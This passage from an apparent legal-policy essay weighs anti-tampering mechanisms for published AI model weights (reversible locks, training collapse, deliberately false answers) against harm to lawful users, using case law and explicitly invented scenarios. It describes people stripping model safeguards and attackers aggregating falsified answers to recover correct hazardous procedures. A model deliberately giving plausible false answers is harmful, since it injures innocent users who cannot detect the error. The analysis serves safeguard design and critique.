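| Reversible lock | Time, until the provider releases the lock | Acceptable for safety or revenue if lawful users get out quickly and free of charge |
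| Collapse | The training run and the modified copy | Acceptable for safety only, with visible failure, notice, and tests in neighbouring fields |
| Falsification | Possibly their health, without knowing why | Not acceptable in published weights on present evidence |
| Damage outside the model | Files, equipment or other programs | Never acceptable |

The order reflects how much a user loses, whether they can recover it, and whether they can tell that something is wrong. It is only a starting point. For example, a SEAM model that has lost some ability but still writes fluently should rank close to falsification, because its users can't see the failure.

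The order of missing capability and reversible locks is debatable. If a provider filters toxicology out of the training data, every hospital loses it, whereas a lock can give approved hospitals access. Missing capability comes first in the table because it breaks nothing the user has built and does not suddenly change how the model behaves. A provider may still have good reasons to reject filtering. Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and that it is an open question whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking, which are closely tied to defensive security work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that nobody yet understands which capabilities filtering works for.

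Cheng and colleagues give the clearest description of a reversible lock. The user sends the owner a coded version of a query and receives a permission token that works only for that query. The model answers almost as well as the original with the token, and worse without it. Cheng and colleagues prove that no such scheme can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited permitted queries. The lock makes the user depend on the owner. If the owner's server fails at night, a hospital may lose its model until morning, so a lock on a medical model needs an emergency release.

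Katz and colleagues' built-in shut-off counts as a reversible lock only if the provider gives lawful users a way to release it. Otherwise it belongs in the same category as collapse, although its failure is at least obvious.

Damage outside the model includes overwriting people's files, as the node-ipc package did. A provider that has already disabled the model gains little extra protection by attacking the computer it runs on.

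### Three other views of the limit

Some people would ban falsification outright. Someone who gets a refusal or nonsense can look elsewhere, but a plausible wrong answer gives them no reason to. They are injured because they trusted an answer that the provider trained the model to make convincing. A ban is also simple to enforce, because nobody has to estimate the chance of an attack and a provider can't get its design approved by producing a favourable estimate.

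For published weights, a ban on false answers seems right at present. The best argument against it is that people accept deception in other kinds of security. Russinovich traces the idea back to the astronomer Clifford Stoll, who planted fabricated documents for a computer intruder to find, and few people would object to that. But Stoll's documents were on a system the intruder had no right to use, whereas anyone can republish a model to people who know nothing about the trap. A ban would be harder to defend if researchers learned to make false answers that reliably fail without hurting anyone and never spread to innocent questions. Russinovich says safe use would need better supervision of the false answers than the study achieved.

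Another view is that providers owe nothing to people who strip safeguards. The provider gave the model away and warned that it would fail if modified, and the only person who lost anything could have avoided the loss by leaving the safeguards alone. Property law offers some support. In *Quigley v. Clough* (1899), a Massachusetts court refused damages to a person hurt by a barbed-wire fence while crossing private land without permission. Bohlen and Burns found no English or American decision that made an owner liable to a trespasser for such a barrier, and losing a copy of a free model is surely a smaller injury than a wound from barbed wire.

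This argument works well for a disclosed collapse mechanism when the licence forbids safety removal. It works less well when the licence does not mention it, since safety testers and novelists remove safeguards too. Bohlen and Burns also thought that an owner who used an unusual device had to warn likely intruders and keep the injury in proportion to the value of the property. The argument does not apply to people who later use the stripped copy. Even if the remover deserves nothing, a patient or student who relies on the copy has done nothing wrong, and negligence law determines who pays for that person's injury.

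The third view is that the risk of catastrophe justifies harsher measures. Its best legal support is the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025). After Russia invaded Ukraine, the British government froze the worldwide assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen. The majority upheld the freeze, though they accepted that its effect on his family was severe and open-ended. They held that a less direct connection between a measure and its aim may be enough when a very important public interest is at stake. The government only had to show that the freeze made a plausible contribution to the combined effect of all the sanctions. A provider can argue that a man-made pandemic would be at least as grave, and that no single safeguard will prevent one either.

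Arithmetic can also support this view. Suppose an attack would kill a million people, and falsification lowers the chance of it by 1 in 100,000 more than collapse would. Falsification then saves ten more lives than collapse on average. If its false answers kill two innocent people, it still saves eight more on balance. The law of traps also gives people more latitude to defend lives than to defend property.

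The result depends on the probability of 1 in 100,000, which nobody has measured. At 1 in 10 million, falsification saves an expected 0.1 lives and causes two deaths. A provider that wants to use a mechanism will prefer the higher estimate. The same reasoning would also permit a provider to destroy people's files if the catastrophe were large enough.

The reasoning in *Shvidler* also applies poorly to a company. The majority gave ministers wide latitude because ministers have a constitutional responsibility for national security and more expertise in it than courts. The government also kept the sanctions under review, and Shvidler could apply for a licence to spend money on his basic needs, whereas a provider can't relax a mechanism in weights that people have already downloaded. Even with those protections, Lord Leggatt dissented. He saw no rational connection between freezing Shvidler's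 assets and restraining Russia, and thought judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to the government on whether a measure strikes a fair balance.

Catastrophic risk is therefore a good reason to accept collapse where a lock would not work, provided tests show that collapse works. To justify anything harsher, a provider would need much better evidence than anyone has now. The provider would also have a stronger case if a public authority had reviewed the evidence and ordered the mechanism, because courts could then defer to that authority.

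### A poison-control centre fine-tunes a collapsing model

The three releases below are invented, and so are their figures unless the text names a source.

A provider adds a collapse mechanism to an existing model to make it harder to use for chemical weapons, then publishes it. The notice warns that harmful training will ruin a copy, but doesn't mention toxicology. People carry out 5,000 lawful fine-tuning runs a year. The mechanism misfires in 30 of the 100 runs that involve toxicology and in 5 of the other 4,900.

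A poison-control centre fine-tunes the model on 40,000 anonymised calls. The model's score on a general test drops from 60 to 51, though it still writes fluently. The centre discovers the problem when it tests the model on 200 questions whose answers it knows, before any caller has relied on the model. The centre has lost £20,000 in computing and staff time.

The mechanism passes the early questions. It protects lives, and outside testers found that it stopped 60 of 100 moderately skilled people from making a usable stripped copy. Stripping the model would remove its refusals along with the other safeguards, and it was too late to filter the training data.

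The release is disproportionate as published because its misfire rate in toxicology is 30 per cent, even though the provider can truthfully advertise an overall rate of 0.7 per cent. The people it harms most are therefore those who treat poisonings, which are part of the harm the provider wants to prevent. The centre can download the original again, but the same training would probably ruin it again.

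If all 35 false triggers cost as much as this one, the yearly loss is £700,000. There could be injuries as well, because not every organisation will test as carefully. Suppose three damaged copies go into use, each serves 10,000 callers, and the damage injures one caller in 50,000. Then

$$K\,u\,r=3\times10{,}000\times\frac{1}{50{,}000}=0.6$$

That is about three injured callers every five years. The release would then also break the rule on hidden harm to outsiders.

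The provider could try to fix this by training the mechanism to stay inactive during lawful toxicology training. A design like SEAM would need this added, because Wang and colleagues use their ordinary questions only to determine which abilities harmful training will damage. The provider would also have to test the fix, because Proud and Fram tried to protect a neighbouring skill while removing a programming skill, but still damaged the neighbouring one.

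A more reliable change is an exception for organisations like the centre. The provider could fine-tune an undefended copy for them and host it on its own servers, so that the copy never circulates. This is similar to the licences that were available to Shvidler. If all 100 toxicology projects used the exception, only 5 false triggers would remain and the yearly loss would fall to £100,000. The centre would have to share its data and rely on the provider's servers, which is a real drawback. With this exception, a notice that names toxicology, and a failure that users can see, the collapse mechanism would pass.

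The provider could have found the problem earlier through staged deployment, which Casper and colleagues describe as giving people partial access before a full release. Twenty toxicology runs at that stage would almost certainly have revealed a 30 per cent misfire rate.

### A falsifying model reaches a chemistry student

Another provider publishes a model that gives false answers to hazardous requests once someone removes its safeguards. The provider states this clearly on the download page. Somebody removes the safeguards anyway and uploads the modified model with a blank description, and other people make three compressed copies of it.

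A chemistry student downloads one of the copies because the original kept refusing questions about her coursework. She asks how to dispose of a leftover chemical. The question is close enough to a hazardous request to trigger a false answer, and she burns her hand.

Suppose each of the four versions has 1,500 innocent users, and each user asks one question like hers in a year. The mechanism adds an error to 5 per cent of the answers, and one user in ten acts without checking. Russinovich's audit found that about 7 per cent of the defended models' answers might have increased the hazard. Using that figure for the added errors,

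$$K\,u\,r=4\times1{,}500\times(0.05\times0.1\times0.07)=2.1$$

That makes about two dangerous mistakes a year. The true number could well be higher, because an error in a safety instruction is more likely to be dangerous than one in a weapons procedure.

The aim is as good as in the poison-control case, but how well the mechanism works is less certain. Russinovich tested whether an attacker could combine many answers to the same question into a complete, correct procedure. This succeeded for about 8 per cent of the prompts with the defended Qwen3-14B and about 62 per cent with Qwen3.5-27B. Each test used only 24 prompts, so the rates are rough, but a patient attacker has a good chance of getting a correct procedure from Qwen3.5-27B.

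In a milder design, a stripped copy declines hazardous requests and displays a message that someone has altered it. In the provider's tests, false answers stopped 45 of 60 malicious users from getting a working procedure, and the visible message stopped 40. The two designs gave comparable protection, so the false answers were unnecessary.

The harm to outsiders would decide the case even without that alternative. If the visible message had stopped only 20 of the 60, the provider could fairly say that no milder measure would have worked. But the student would still have burned her hand because of a planted error she could not recognise, and the provider's notice never reached her. Someone who accepts the catastrophic-risk view will want to know what the other 25 malicious users might have done. Unless the provider has evidence about that, the proposed limit applies and the release fails.

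With the visible message, the student would see that the copy was unreliable and could ask her supervisor. Attackers would see the message too, so the provider would lose some protection. But a mistaken trigger would leave an innocent user without an answer, and nobody would follow a false instruction.

### A model collapses to protect revenue

The last provider publishes its weights for free and sells commercial fine-tuning licences for £50,000. Universities and charities may fine-tune without paying. However, the mechanism can't distinguish them from commercial users, so the model collapses after any fine-tuning done without a secret key, which only paying customers receive. The failure is obvious, and the download page describes it accurately.

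In a year, people fine-tune the model 2,000 times without a key. Firms that should have bought a licence account for 300 of these runs, and the other 1,700 are lawful. If 60 of the firms would otherwise have paid, the provider has £3 million at stake. Each lawful user loses £2,000 on average, or £3.4 million across the 1,700.

Revenue is a legitimate interest, the mechanism works, and everyone who reads the download page knows about it. The release is still disproportionate because a milder measure would be enough. The provider could make the model refuse to train without a key, explain why, and give universities and charities a free key within minutes. If applying takes each of them £50 worth of time, their total loss falls from £3.4 million to £85,000. Firms that should pay still can't fine-tune without a key, so the provider keeps nearly all of its protection.

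Cheng and colleagues describe an even milder option, which is to place a fingerprint in the model so that the owner can recognise it later, and to combine this with financial penalties for unauthorised use. They call this "next-day security" because it detects violations afterwards instead of preventing them. That is usually enough when the violation is an unpaid licence fee.

The Milan court's decision for Nintendo is weak support for the provider, because people mainly used PC Box's devices for piracy, whereas by the provider's own figures 85 per cent of the runs without a key are lawful. Even if all 2,000 runs broke the licence, the lock would protect the revenue about as well as collapse and would destroy nobody's work. The provider would have an argument for collapse only if tests showed that people regularly broke the lock but could not break the collapse mechanism. It would then have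 to explain why it could not sue the firms for the £50,000.
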